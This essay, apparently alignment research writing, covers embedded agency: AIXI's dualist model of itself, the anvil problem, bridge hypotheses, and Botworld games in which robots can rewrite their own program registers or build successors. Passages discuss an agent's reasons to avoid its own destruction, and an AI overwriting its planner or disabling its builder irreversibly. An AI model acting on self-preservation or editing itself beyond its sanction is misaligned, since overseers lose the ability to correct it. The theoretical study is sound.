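# Self-modification and embedded agency: does an AI's successor inherit its understanding of being part of the world?

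## Agents inside their world, and what counts as a successor

Embedded agency is the study of agents that are part of the world they act on. Every physical robot is such an agent. Its program is stored on a memory chip inside its body, so anything that can reach the chip, including the robot's own arm, can change what the robot does next. The standard mathematical theories of rational choice instead treat the agent's reasoning as outside the world and connected to it only by inputs and outputs, much as a player is connected to a video game.

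A robot that can rewrite its own program might still model itself as the person holding the controller. Its model of the world may accurately cover the shelves, the doors, the weight of a crate, and even the file on its own disk that holds its planning program, but lack any link between that file and the robot's next move. If the robot uses this model to predict what happens when it overwrites the file, it will predict that the file changes and the same person keeps choosing its moves. In fact, the new program will choose them. Anyone who wants guarantees about a system that improves itself needs to know whether the new program will share this mistake, correct it, or make it worse with each rewrite, and whether a correct picture would survive the same process, because a guarantee about the first program is of little use if it lapses at the first edit.

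The robot in this example is an embedded agent, because its environment computes it and can change it. It is also a dualist agent (many authors write "Cartesian"), because its model places its own reasoning outside the world. The robot can be both because "dualist" describes only its model. It lacks an understanding of its own embeddedness, which means predicting and choosing as if its memory, reasoning and future actions depended on physical parts that can change. This understanding is a matter of how a robot plans, so one that prints "I run on a chip" could still lack it.

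### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains the difference through two characters. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees only the screen and touches only the controller, so for him the game is a function that turns button presses into pixels. His mind can hold the whole game and every other game it might be. He is uncertain only about which of these games he is playing, and he never has to think about himself.

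Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to steer. She has an environment rather than a given function to optimize, and her own decision is a fact about that environment. She is smaller than the environment, so she cannot store an accurate copy of it. She is made of the same material as everything else, so she can improve herself but can also break.

Demski and Garrabrant sort Emmy's difficulties into four areas. Decision theory has to explain what it means for an embedded agent to pick the best action when it may already be able to predict which action it will take. Embedded world-models is the problem of reasoning with models that fit inside the agent when the true world is too large to be one of them. Robust delegation is the problem of bringing about a more capable agent that still serves the first agent's goals. Subsystem alignment is the problem of keeping an agent's internal parts,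 some of which may run their own searches, from working against the whole. The survey treats all four as views of a single problem. The robot's case supports this, because whether its replacement will be trustworthy is a question of robust delegation, but the replacement has to get a world-model right.

### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Alexei has an exact mathematical counterpart, an ideal agent called AIXI. It combines a method of prediction with a method of planning.

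The method of prediction is Solomonoff induction, after Ray Solomonoff, who proposed it in the 1960s. Imagine a universal Turing machine, which is a computer that can run any program, and feed it coin flips in place of a program. The prior probability of some data $x$ is the chance that the machine's output begins with $x$:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $U$ is the machine, $p$ is a program, $\ell(p)$ is its length in bits, and $x*$ is any output that starts with $x$. A ten-bit program gets a weight of 1/1024 and a twenty-bit program about one millionth, so short explanations get the most weight, but every computable explanation gets some. To predict, one keeps the programs that have reproduced the data so far and combines their next outputs according to their weights.

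This works well in theory. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) derives a limit on the predictor's total error for any computable sequence. The error at each step is the square of the difference between one and the probability the predictor gave to the correct next symbol. Over all time, these errors add up to at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sequence. Because the total is finite, the errors approach zero. The guarantee holds only if the true world is in the predictor's hypothesis class, the set of possible worlds to which it can give nonzero probability.

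AIXI uses this predictor to plan. In the notation of Demski and Garrabrant, its action at step $k$ is

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \dots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program that stands for one possible world. The machine $U$ runs $q$ on a list of actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, and $q$ prints the observation $o$ and numerical reward $r$ that the agent would receive at each step. The last sum adds up the weights of all the worlds that would produce exactly those observations and rewards in response to those actions. Since the actions, observations and rewards include everything that has already happened, worlds that contradict the past drop out. The square bracket is the total reward from the present step $k$ to the final step $m$. The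 sums over $o$ and $r$ average over the observations and rewards the agent might receive. Each "max" picks the best action at a later step, given what the agent will have seen by then, and "arg max" at the front returns the action to take now.

The assumption about AIXI's own future is in the later "max" signs. Suppose that $k$ is tonight and $m$ is tomorrow, and that one of tonight's options is to overwrite the planner with a program that always drives into the wall. The formula scores this option as if tomorrow's action will be the best one available tomorrow. It never treats the wall-driving program as the source of that action. Hutter makes this assumption explicit by defining the value of the remaining steps as the expected reward when the optimal policy generates all the remaining outputs.

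No choice of world-program $q$ can repair this, because $q$ receives the actions as input. It can ignore them, which lets AIXI represent a dead motor or a severed arm, but it cannot make tomorrow's action anything other than the maximizing one. Hutter also models agent and environment as separate Turing machines that share an action tape and a perception tape, while each has a private work tape that the other cannot read or write. (He describes AIXI as "embedded" in an unknown environment, but he means only that it exchanges signals with one.) Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, therefore class AIXI as a Cartesian dualist, with a fixed policy that nothing in the environment can overwrite. The standard illustration is the anvil problem, in which such an agent has no reason to expect that an anvil dropped on its computer would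 end its thinking.

Successors raise a further difficulty for AIXI. Its possible worlds are all things that a program can compute, or at least approximate from below, but AIXI itself is harder to compute than any of them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that a world containing another AIXI therefore lies outside AIXI's hypothesis class. If an AIXI somehow built a second AIXI, it could no longer represent its surroundings exactly, and Solomonoff's guarantee, the theory's main assurance, would no longer apply. This does not prove that its predictions would be bad.

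### AIXItl, a version that a computer could run

Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute its prior. Hutter therefore describes AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that use at most $t$ steps per cycle. Before it acts, AIXItl generates every proof up to a set length and looks for proofs that a program never overstates its expected reward. It keeps only the programs that have such a proof and are at most $l$ bits long. In each cycle, it runs all the remaining programs on the history so far. Each program proposes an action and estimates future reward, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate.

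Hutter proves that, when agents are ranked by these estimates, AIXItl ranks at least as high as any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. But its computation time per cycle is on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$. For programs of only 100 bits, $2^l$ is already more than $10^{30}$, and the initial search through proofs typically takes even more computation. Hutter thinks a direct implementation is possible, at best, for toy environments.

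AIXItl is computable but still dualist. A big enough computer could run it, so unlike AIXI it could be a physical object with a chip that someone might damage. Yet its reward estimates refer to the same mixture of worlds as AIXI's, with the same actions arriving from outside. Making the ideal agent finite also does not, by itself, give it a correct model of who will act later, and there is a small mismatch even in normal operation. Each candidate program estimates what will happen if it chooses every action up to the horizon, but AIXItl may switch to a different candidate in the next cycle. Hutter notes that a candidate must therefore be able to continue a strategy that another one began, which is hard to do in the middle of a chess game.

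### Rewriting oneself and building another

A dualist theory can be patched to allow for some self-modification. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) defines a self-modifying agent as a function $\pi$ that takes the history $h$ and returns a pair, $\pi(h) = \langle a', \pi' \rangle$: an action $a'$, and the policy $\pi'$ that will be in charge afterwards. The value of being agent $\pi$ after history $h$ is then

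$$v(\pi, h) = u(h) + \gamma\, v(\pi', ha')$$

where $u(h)$ is the utility of the history so far, $\gamma$ a discount on the future, and $ha'$ the history with the new action added. After the first term the old policy $\pi$ has disappeared. Everything later depends on $\pi'$, and the equation is the same whether $\pi'$ is a lightly edited copy of $\pi$ or a complete stranger to it. Formally, then, to modify oneself is to choose a successor.

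This improves on AIXI's formula, in which the future actor could never differ from the present one, but it covers only changes that the agent makes through its own official output. In the earlier models by Schmidhuber and by Orseau and Ring that *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* cites, an agent can change its program but not the hardware that executes it. These models also leave out physical changes that someone else, such as a technician, might make to the hardware.

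For an agent that is physically part of its world, nothing in the physics marks the point at which modifying itself becomes building another machine. Suppose the robot has written a new planning program. It could save the program over its own planner tonight, or load it into an identical chassis and then switch itself off. Either way, the new program starts work tomorrow in a body with the same abilities, and the robot has to settle the same questions beforehand: what the program will do, whether it serves the robot's goals, and whether it will treat its own chip as something that can change. There are also cases in between, such as moving half the circuit boards across. Only a dualist has a use for a dividing point, because the dualist believes in an agent that sits outside the world and stays the same while the world changes.

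In their treatment of robust delegation, Demski and Garrabrant write that to an embedded agent, "the future self is not privileged; it is just another part ...". They consider even the separation of self-preservation and successor-building into two problems a leftover of dualism. People resist this view because humans can easily grow older and change their minds, but can't easily clone themselves and edit the clone. This difference is due to human biology, since copying software and editing the copy is routine.

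A successor is any later agent that an earlier agent's actions bring about, including a modified version of the earlier agent. A lineage is an agent together with all the successors that descend from it. Research on "tiling" already uses this broad notion of a successor. *Tiling agents theory* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes its subject as the theory of self-modifying agents that build successors very similar to themselves, like repeated tiles on a plane, and so treats self-modification and building a successor together. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) says that a property tiles if agents keep it over time. (Earlier work required agents to prove things about their own actions, and was hindered by Löb's theorem, which limits how far a formal system can prove that its own proofs are reliable.) An agent's understanding of its own embeddedness is a property in this sense,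 so one can ask whether it tiles.

The equivalence depends on what the agent wants. It holds for an agent whose goal concerns the state of the world. If the goal is to get crates onto the right shelves, for example, it doesn't matter which machine moves them. AIXI's goal, however, is to maximize the sum of the rewards that arrive on its own input, and that sum doesn't include rewards received by a second machine, however similar. An agent of this kind benefits from building a successor only if the successor's work leads to rewards on its own input.

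### What still differs in practice

Even where the problem is the same in principle, the circumstances can differ greatly in whether the builder survives and how many attempts it gets. A robot that loads the new program into a second chassis and stays switched on can watch the result, compare it with what it expected, and intervene. If it overwrites its only planner instead, nobody is left who remembers what the old planner was for. A workshop can build a dozen trial machines and scrap eleven, but a robot that disables its own ability to make edits cannot try again.

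Both self-modification and successor-building can be reversible or irreversible. A robot can overwrite its planner as a repeatable experiment if it first stores a backup and a simple timer restores that backup whenever the new program fails to report in. But if it builds a separate machine that disables its builder when it starts, it gets only one try. Evaluating any proposed change therefore requires asking who will be left to correct it, and with what powers.

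Hutter describes a related predicament. A reward-seeking robot may work perfectly until its battery is nearly flat, then stop for good, earning no further reward. It has no time to learn about recharging by failing to recharge. Hutter concludes that such a robot cannot start from scratch and needs some built-in abilities that keep it running, comparable to an animal's reflexes or a protected childhood. A robot with one chance to overwrite its planner is in much the same position, because if it needs to know that its planner chooses its moves, it has to know this before the edit.

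## What it takes to understand that one's own mind is physical

Knowing that a physical planner chooses one's moves takes several abilities, and a robot can have some of them without the rest. Four questions separate them:

- Representation: does the agent's hypothesis class contain any world in which its own later choices depend on a physical part that can change?
- Belief: does the agent give such worlds enough probability to affect what it does?
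- Use: when the agent compares actions, does the comparison take this dependence into account?
- Extension: does the agent apply the belief to kinds of change that it has never met?

A robot fails on representation if its controller is outside the world in every scenario it can consider. It fails on belief if it can consider that its controller is part of the world but gives this a probability of one in a billion. It fails on use if it can correctly tell an engineer that a robot whose planner steers into a wall will hit the wall, yet plans tomorrow's route as if it will be there to choose the turns. It fails on extension if it has learned from a hundred software updates that updates change its behavior, yet sees no reason to keep its memory chip away from a strong magnet.

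The magnet would cause an atypical self-modification, which is a kind of change that the agent has not experienced or been trained on, often made by a route other than its normal update mechanism. Whether a change is atypical depends on the agent's history, not on the size of the change or the part that changes. A software update is routine for a robot that gets one every week but atypical for one that has run the same program since it left the factory. In *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, Perrier (2026) uses "strong" self-modification for changes that reach a system's evaluators, its models of itself and the tests by which it recognizes itself as the same system. If engineers revise a robot's self-model every night, those changes are strong but no longer atypical. When a bit flips because the chip overheated for the first time, the change is atypical but may not be strong.

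### Source code, fear and facts about computers

Having a copy of its own source code is not enough for an agent to understand that its mind is physical. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) debates this with Xia, an invented defender of AIXI. Xia proposes attaching a scanner to AIXItl that sweeps over its transistors and prints a 0 or a 1 on its input tape for each one, so that AIXItl would in time learn how its computations correspond to its hardware. Bensinger replies that AIXItl would treat the readings as just more input, and could predict every one while still assuming that its future actions will come from correctly updating on its present memories.

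A program can even contain its own complete text; programmers call such a program a quine. But as one commenter on the dialogue pointed out, this doesn't let the program find itself inside a universe it is modeling.

An agent can fear damage and act to avoid it without understanding that its mind is physical. A commenter gave the example of a train that brakes automatically at high speed, which protects the train even though it has no model of itself. Xia's example is a human who presses a punishment button whenever AIXI approaches something dangerous. If AIXI predicts low reward near volcanoes, it will avoid them even if it doesn't know what death is.

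Bensinger gives three reasons why this would be unreliable. First, AIXI would learn to predict what its trainers consider deadly, so it would ignore an exotic threat if it expected them to overlook it. Second, it would learn to fear small, brief punishments, and might still jump off a cliff to check for a large reward at the bottom. Third, it might notice that the trainers' hands move toward the button before each punishment, and try the cliff when nobody is there. All three are failures of extension, because they concern situations outside the training. Bensinger adds that an agent with accurate beliefs and almost any goal has reasons to avoid its own destruction, but an agent that has only the fear is much less likely to arrive at accurate beliefs.

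Knowledge of computers can fall short in a similar way, since a robot could store the full specifications of its own chip without recognizing that its next move depends on that chip.

### Bridge hypotheses

Bensinger calls the general problem naturalized induction. *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, an earlier post in his series, explains that the leading models of induction do not let a reasoner treat its own computations as processes in the world. To fix this, he proposes giving the agent physical hypotheses, which describe the world, and bridge hypotheses, which link some of the physical states in that world to the agent's own experience.

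The post uses a toy agent called Cai, which sees a sequence of cyan, magenta and yellow and has to predict the next color. Suppose Cai explains the sequence by a grid of black, white and gray tiles that change according to fixed rules. There is no cyan anywhere in the grid, so Cai also needs a hypothesis such as "when the tile beside me is black, I see cyan". The same sequence might fit a simple pairing of tiles and colors with complicated tile rules, or a more complicated pairing with simpler rules. Bensinger gives no formula for choosing between them, but by analogy with Solomonoff induction one could weight each combination by

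$$2^{-\ell(\text{world})\,-\,\ell(\text{bridge})}$$

where $\ell$ is again length in bits. Ten bits saved in the tile rules would then pay for ten extra bits in the bridge.

AIXI's only bridge, fixed in advance, is that it perceives whatever the world-program prints. Bensinger calls this an axiom because no evidence can revise it. AIXI can be uncertain about which program printed a 3, but it can't consider whether its perception of the 3 is some pattern of bits inside that program. An agent with flexible bridges can, so it can also consider a world in which erasing that pattern changes or stops the agent's experience.

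One commenter doubted that bridges solve anything, because AIXI can learn a link between the world and its perceptions and still be a dualist. Suppose it holds a magnifying glass in front of its camera and sees the world upside down. It can check that the lamps are still overhead and conclude that the glass flips the image. A bridge differs from a lens partly because a lens affects only the agent's input. To understand that a chip chooses its moves, an agent also needs a link between physical states and its own reasoning and decisions. Bensinger does mean bridges to cover an agent's internal computations. But even a complete set of bridges mainly solves the problem of representation, and the agent's rule for choosing actions must still use them.

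Bensinger concedes that the proposal is informal. *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, another post in the series, says that a permanent line between physical and bridge hypotheses could give one kind the wrong penalty for complexity. The formula above assumes that each bit gets the same penalty on both sides. The post also says that a scheme that suits one kind of brain might not predict the new experiences that would follow from expanding the visual cortex onto new hardware. That would be an atypical self-modification, so bridge hypotheses do not guarantee extension to such cases either.

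A rival approach starts from decisions. A commenter on *Solomonoff Cartesianism*, the post before the AIXI dialogue, argued that updateless decision theory had already solved the problem. In this theory, a decision is a logical fact about what an algorithm outputs, and logical facts have physical consequences. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, implies that no computer will ever find a counterexample to it. Similarly, if an agent's algorithm outputs "left", every machine that correctly runs the algorithm will go left. This answers the question of use, but the agent still has to find out which machines run its algorithm and recognize when a damaged or edited machine has stopped doing so. Later work has tried to make naturalized induction mathematically precise. One example is infra-Bayesian physicalism, covered in the AXRP podcast episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022).

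### The anvil problem

Suppose a robot runs AIXItl on a computer in its head and can choose whether to drop an anvil on its head. AIXItl estimates the observations and rewards that follow each action, so it will expect more of them after the anvil hits. Bensinger suggests that what it expects would depend on its past. If grit has often blurred its camera lens, it might expect to see better once the camera is out of the way. If it has learned about its hardware, it might expect to lift heavier things without a clumsy body.

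Xia tries several repairs. AIXI already ignores rewards after its final step, which somewhat resembles mortality, but the programmer sets that step in advance, while an accident can come at any time. A more promising repair is to add a special "death" symbol that only further death symbols can follow, or to allow world-programs that halt. Solomonoff's mixture already includes programs that eventually stop printing but run forever. A program that stops printing before the final step adds nothing to the expected reward, so AIXI can represent an end to its inputs.

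The difficulty is then getting AIXI to expect its own death. Bensinger argues that for any program that prints the data so far and then "death" forever, some shorter program prints the same data and continues with more of the same. If AIXI has never seen the death symbol, it will not strongly expect it. Xia objects that a predictor shown 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 would rate the continuation 2, 0, 0, 0 highly, so it can predict that a sequence will fall to zero and stay there. But a robot's experience before the blow doesn't decline steadily like this. It rises and falls irregularly, and every earlier punishment has ended. Bensinger compares this to a morning when your toaster keeps burning you in implausible ways, which would not lead you to conclude that one more attempt at making toast will end the universe.

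Several commenters objected that humans are no better, because small children would injure themselves badly without their parents. Bensinger replies that the same accident can have different causes. A newborn may drop an anvil on its head because it has never seen anything dangerous happen, which more experience will fix. But if a dualist does so because its prior (the probabilities it starts with) favors the wrong explanations, more experience of the usual kind may not help.

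This shows only that AIXI might lack the right reason not to drop the anvil, not that it would drop it. Fixing this one case would not solve the wider problem. An AIXI that expected no reward after death would avoid a fatal blow, since its rule for choosing actions already avoids low reward, but it could still misjudge a non-fatal blow that damaged its planner and left the rest of the robot working. Bensinger wants sensible reasoning about death to follow from a general way of reasoning about changes to the agent.

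### A drug never taken before

People also have trouble predicting the effects of changes they have never experienced. Bensinger admits that he couldn't say in any detail what an unfamiliar hallucinogen would do to him. But he could study its effects on other people, mice and simulated brains, and apply the results to himself because he takes his own brain to be similar. People can learn about physical minds by studying others, and can use what they learn to predict their own response to a new drug because their minds are physical too.

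AIXI could study the same brains and predict them at least as well. According to Bensinger, it would not take the last step, because it does not count itself as a member of the class. AIXItl also needs far more computation than any of its candidate programs may use, so no candidate can simulate it in full. Xia replies that a small program can hold generalizations about a larger one, as a brain can think about a galaxy.

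A commenter proposed supplying the missing step by putting several AIXItls in a room with cameras and mirrors and letting each read the others' observations and rewards. The simplest explanation of all this data might compute every machine in the same way, including the one doing the predicting. If someone then drops an anvil on one machine and its readings turn to garbage, the others have a reason to stay away from anvils. Another reader had already objected to a simpler version of this proposal, arguing that a twin's destruction is just one more input to the survivor, whose own inputs never stop. The garbage readings partly meet this objection because they show what damage does to a machine's data. But the survivors will learn to avoid anvils from them only if they already favor the explanation on which they are machines of the same kind.

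Someone can also accept that a drug impairs judgment and fail to use that belief when planning. For example, they may plan to take the drug first and decide afterwards whether to drive home, which relies on the judgment that the drug will alter. To use the belief, they could hand the car keys to a friend before taking the drug.

### An oracle with no "me"

An AI system could know a great deal about its own hardware without having any concept of itself. Byrnes (2019), in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, proposes building such a system deliberately. It would learn a model of the world by predicting data from the internet, and people would then question that model, for example by asking for the least improbable scenario in which someone finds a cure for cancer. Byrnes reasons that a system with no idea that it is a physical computation would have no motive to manipulate people or preserve itself.

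Suppose the oracle runs on a supercomputer in Mexico and has read news stories about an AI project on that machine. It may even have read its own source code. Byrnes argues that it still would not conclude that the project is "me", because no amount of third-person information yields a first-person point of view. Bensinger makes a related point about AIXI, writing that it "can entertain every physical hypothesis, but not every indexical hypothesis". An indexical hypothesis is about which thing in the world is oneself.

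The oracle could do well on much of what the four questions test. If asked, it might correctly predict how the machine in Mexico would behave with altered code, even when the alterations were unusual. Byrnes suggests asking it, in the third person, how scientists could improve this type of system. So designing a good successor may not require the thought "this is me". But the oracle makes no plans, so the question of use hardly arises. An agent that plans needs to treat that machine as the source of its own later actions. Byrnes expects that an agent built this way would immediately start to model itself, with results that are hard to predict.

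It is less clear whether anyone could build such an oracle. A commenter argued that two of Byrnes's three examples, a descendant of the language model GPT-2 and an algorithm resembling the human neocortex, could easily become self-aware, because knowing that it affects the world helps a predictor. The commenter also saw no way to tell in advance which systems would remain unaware. Byrnes's third example was a hypercomputer running Solomonoff induction. He first wrote that its world-model would not include the fact that it is such a computer, but later retracted this. The hypercomputer selects a predictive program, and it is unclear whether that program would have a concept of itself. This uncertainty also applies to AIXI, which uses the same method of prediction.

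### Can AIXI learn that it has a body?

Hutter does not expect the anvil problem to matter in practice, according to a rough summary by a commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* who had discussed it with him. On this view, an agent forms a model of itself by watching itself act, as you see your own hand, the pen and the words when you write on paper. AIXI may find no pattern in its own action bits, but it will find patterns in their visible results and use these to build a model of its hardware. The commenter allowed that this model might leave out the part of the hardware that produces and stores the action bits.

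This answers the question of belief well for everything that carries out the agent's commands, such as motors, wires and batteries. If AIXI has seen its commands fail when a motor jammed, it can predict that all of them would fail if its body were crushed, and so avoid the anvil. Another commenter imagined one AIXI spread over several machines that share their data. Each time it loses a machine, it can no longer see or act there, so it can work out what losing every machine would mean. The commenter claimed only that AIXI could handle death sensibly, and left open how it would treat other changes, such as cutting the cables between the machines.

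Overwriting the planner is harder for AIXI to describe, because the motors keep working and only the source of the commands changes. One kind of world-program AIXI could try simulates the whole robot, including its chip, and ignores the actions that AIXI sends. It may be physically accurate, but it is useless for planning because every action leads to the same reward. Another kind inserts AIXI's actions at the motor wires. This makes it useful for planning, but AIXI remains the source of the actions in this program even after someone has overwritten the chip.

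A commenter pointed out that AIXI's hypothesis class also contains programs that accept its actions up to some moment and then hand control to a subroutine, which can represent the new planner. AIXI still plans as if it will choose the best later actions, but in such a world those actions have no effect. If AIXI gave this program enough weight, it would evaluate the overwrite correctly. AIXI can therefore partly represent the overwrite, but the subroutine has to be computable, so it can only approximate another AIXI.

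The weak point of this proposal is getting AIXI to believe these programs. Suppose the instruction to hand over control adds 20 bits to a program. The program then starts with about a millionth of the weight of the same program without the instruction. Both make the same predictions until the first overwrite, so earlier experience can't change that ratio. The overwrite would provide evidence for the longer program, but by then the new planner is in charge. The commenter who proposed these programs recognized the difficulty and suggested that AIXI might need some innate assumptions and some teaching, as humans seem to. Proposals to train AIXI through small, safe acts of tampering are attempts to provide that evidence earlier.

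Another commenter disagreed about which program is longer, arguing that a program that exempts the chip from physics has to single it out, whereas one that applies the same physics everywhere doesn't have to mention it. Someone replied that every program AIXI gives much weight to must single out the chip anyway, because that is where AIXI's actions and perceptions connect to the world. The reply seems right for AIXI as Hutter defined it, since a useful world-program has to specify where the incoming actions go. But neither commenter calculated the lengths of actual programs.

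The critics' main case concerns how AIXI would use and extend its own hardware. One commenter imagined AIXI discovering a computer, called BRAIN, whose outputs always match its own. AIXI could test the connection by making a trivial change to BRAIN, then start improving the hardware. Bensinger thought this scenario reasonable, but replied that AIXI would always treat BRAIN as a tool, like a shovel or a remote-controlled robot. AIXI would still plan as if its future choices were independent of BRAIN. It would not expect a change to BRAIN unlike anything it had experienced, and so would experiment on BRAIN less carefully than on something it took to be itself. Hutter's reported view does not answer this objection, because it leaves out the hardware that makes the choices.

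Both sides argued informally. Wyeth wrote in 2025 that he had looked for a solid formal proof that AIXI cannot work as an embedded agent and could not find one. Wyeth and Hutter then investigated the claim, with both positive and negative results. Their analysis focuses on a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as its perceptions. This variant can at least represent a future in which its next action is not the best one available.

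## When an agent that places itself outside the world can edit its own code

AIXI can act on its beliefs about its hardware only through its output channel. A physical computer also affects the world in other ways, because other machines can read its memory or measure its heat. A side channel is any physical influence between an agent and its environment other than the official inputs and outputs. AIXI's formula does not account for side channels, so an agent that follows it may do badly when another agent reacts to its program or its temperature, even if it predicts everything it observes.

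### A world where robots can read each other's programs

Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein built a small artificial world called Botworld to study such situations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2014) released it as a technical report that is also a working Haskell program. In a follow-up post, *Exploring Botworld*, Soares says its main use is to put complex agents into simple games to find out where a theory of agency fails.

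Botworld is a grid of cells in which robots can move, lift and drop items, inspect or destroy one another, and build new robots from parts. Each robot has a simple computer whose memory is a row of numbered registers. R0 holds the program, R1 the latest observations and R2 the next command. In each step, the world reads every robot's command from R2, clears that register, carries out the commands and writes the results into R1. It then runs each robot's program for a limited number of instructions.

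*Illiterate Botworld* (Soares, 2014) gives the code without the report's commentary. In this code, a running program can write to any register, including R0, so a robot can replace its own program. But it can't do so by issuing a command in R2, because those commands only move the robot, handle items, and inspect, destroy or build robots.

Botworld omits much of what makes real computers vulnerable. It has no heat, and its registers aren't made of smaller components. Robots can read each other's registers and break each other up for parts, but they can't flip a bit in another robot's memory while that robot is running.

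### Trading one dollar for a hundred

Soares's Precommitment game uses two cells and lasts five steps. A robot called Rob starts in the left cell with cargo worth \$1, and another called Omega starts in the right cell with cargo worth \$100. Rob's player scores the value of everything that robots in the left cell hold at the end. Omega has enough shields that Rob can't destroy it in time.

Omega will drop its cargo in the third step, but only if it is sure that Rob will drop its own cargo in the same step. Simulating Rob's whole program would take Omega too long. It therefore reads Rob's first eight registers, R0 to R7, and trades only if they contain a program that obviously commits Rob to the deal. Beyond the usual program, input and output registers, Omega wants to find this:

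| Register | Contents | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| R3 | Nothing | Lets the program copy registers without any condition |
| R4 | The command "Drop 0" | Drops the first item that Rob is carrying |
| R5 | A wait loop | Waits until the world clears R2, then runs R6 |
| R6 | A short program | Copies R4 into R2, then runs R7 |
| R7 | Another wait loop | Waits until the world clears R2 again, then runs any code Rob likes |

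R3 has to be empty because Botworld's only copying instruction takes effect only if a chosen register is empty. If the program tests R3, which is always empty, it always copies. If it tests R2, it copies only after the world has collected the last command, which is how a wait loop ends.

A robot with these registers will drop its cargo on its next turn, whatever the rest of its memory contains. Omega's check may turn away robots that would have kept their side of the bargain, but Omega cares only about not being cheated. To win, Rob has to do the following:

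1. Move right, then fill the eight registers as Omega wants them.
2. Pass, while Omega reads the registers. The loop in R5 then ends, and R6 places "Drop 0" in R2.
3. Drop the \$1 cargo, as Omega drops the \$100 cargo. The loop in R7 then ends and starts the rest of Rob's program.
4. Lift the \$100 cargo.
5. Move left, and finish at home with \$100.

A small program that comes with Botworld does this. It learns nothing and would fail if Omega changed a single detail of the protocol. Soares agrees that it is hardly a rational agent. It wins because its programmer knew the rules and it can write to its own registers.

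### Why AIXItl never gets the hundred dollars

Suppose Rob's computer is large enough to run AIXItl, with R1 as its input channel and R2 as its output channel. Rob receives a reward only if it finishes in the left cell, and the reward is the value of all the cargo there. We can't expect a learning agent to win the first time, so the game repeats indefinitely and Rob keeps its memory between rounds.

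AIXItl could find the right commands (move right, pass, drop, lift, move left). But when Omega inspects the registers in the second step, it finds parts of AIXItl instead of the program it requires, so it keeps its cargo. Rob has given away its dollar and goes home with nothing. No other sequence of commands does better than staying home with \$1, because AIXItl chooses only what goes into R2, and Omega's decision depends on the other registers. Neither more training nor a larger AIXItl would help. Soares argues that even the uncomputable AIXI would fail if Botworld could contain it.

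An agent can do as well as a rival program by working out what that program would do and then doing it, but only if nobody looks at how the agent reaches its decisions. Soares and Fallenstein describe a robot that pays a second robot only if the second robot's program is "do nothing ever". AIXItl would never get paid, even if it stood still forever, because its registers contain code for working out that it should stand still.

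One commenter replied that AIXI learns from such failures, rejecting every explanation on which standing still earns the reward and keeping those that fit what happened. This is true, but AIXI would then correctly predict that none of its commands earns the reward. Even if its predictions are perfect, it will lose because the winning move is not among its options.

For this reason, the game is weak evidence about what AIXI can understand. Another commenter asked for an argument based on what AIXItl is intelligent enough to choose, not what its body allows it to do, and pointed out that people can't reprogram their brains into a fixed list of commands either. Soares answered that an ideal agent should be able to win such games whether or not people can. His claim was limited to Hutter's optimality proof for AIXItl, which assumes that only the agent's outputs affect the world. Once AIXItl is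 a physical object, this assumption is false and a tiny program can beat it.

Soares also accepts that an AIXItl outside Botworld could design the winning program for Rob. An AIXItl inside Botworld might be able to do something similar. The command for building a robot lets the builder choose the contents of the new robot's registers, and this command goes through R2 like any other. With spare parts on the floor and a few extra steps, an AIXItl could therefore build a second robot with the eight registers that Omega wants. It could write its successor's program but not its own, although the two tasks are the same in principle for an embedded agent. AIXItl has a reason to build the second robot, because its reward in this game counts cargo that other robots bring home.

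### Connecting the output to the source code

The obvious repair is to let AIXItl write to its own program registers. One commenter argued that this ability would not make it a different agent. Any robot that runs AIXItl needs one part that computes outputs and another, a router, that turns them into physical effects. The router in the game sends the outputs to R2, but a different router could send them to all the registers, and the computing part would still be AIXItl.

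Soares replied that the robot would be AIXItl only for the first step. After that, it would run whatever AIXItl had written. The theory's guarantees, such as that the agent's model of its environment improves with more input, apply only to an agent that keeps following the same formula. Soares said we can't even be sure that the new agent will still have a model of its environment.

AIXItl would not take care to write a good replacement either. Its formula assumes that it will still choose the best actions after any edit, so its calculation doesn't favor a program that can learn and plan over one that always moves left.

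Soares thought it might be possible to train a version of AIXItl that has access to its registers, behaves like AIXItl most of the time and still learns to win the game. He did not know how to do this or whether anyone could.

### The first edit would probably be the last

Another commenter thought that such a robot would do very badly, but not because of dualism. The robot starts out knowing nothing about how its registers work, so it would almost immediately replace itself with something that does nothing useful, as would any other agent that didn't know the rules. On this view, the small winning program succeeds because someone who understood Botworld wrote it, not because it has a better theory of itself.

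Botworld's rules support the first part of this objection. The computer has only four kinds of instruction. If R0 contains an invalid instruction, or if the program refers to a register that doesn't exist, the machine produces an error, which in Soares's code erases all the robot's registers. A robot with an empty R0 does nothing, and since Rob's memory carries over between rounds, one bad edit would disable Rob for every later round as well.

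No method of learning can completely avoid this risk. Suppose two worlds look identical at the start, but in one a red button disables the agent forever and a blue button is safe, while in the other the reverse is true. Whatever the agent does first, it does badly in one of them. AIXI's performance guarantees don't cover worlds with irreversible mistakes. The commenter concluded that an ignorant agent could succeed only if editing itself were too difficult to do by accident before it had learned to protect itself.

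But two agents that know equally little about the instruction set can still differ in how carefully they treat R0. An agent that knows R0 chooses its moves has a reason to leave it alone until it has watched what happens to other robots or tried out some code in a spare register. AIXItl can represent the possibility that writing to R0 will end its rewards, but it can do the same for any other action and has no special reason to suspect this one. Ignorance of the rules makes the first edit dangerous, and because AIXItl is a dualist, it would not see that this edit needs more care than lifting a box.

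### Restoring the old program after every edit

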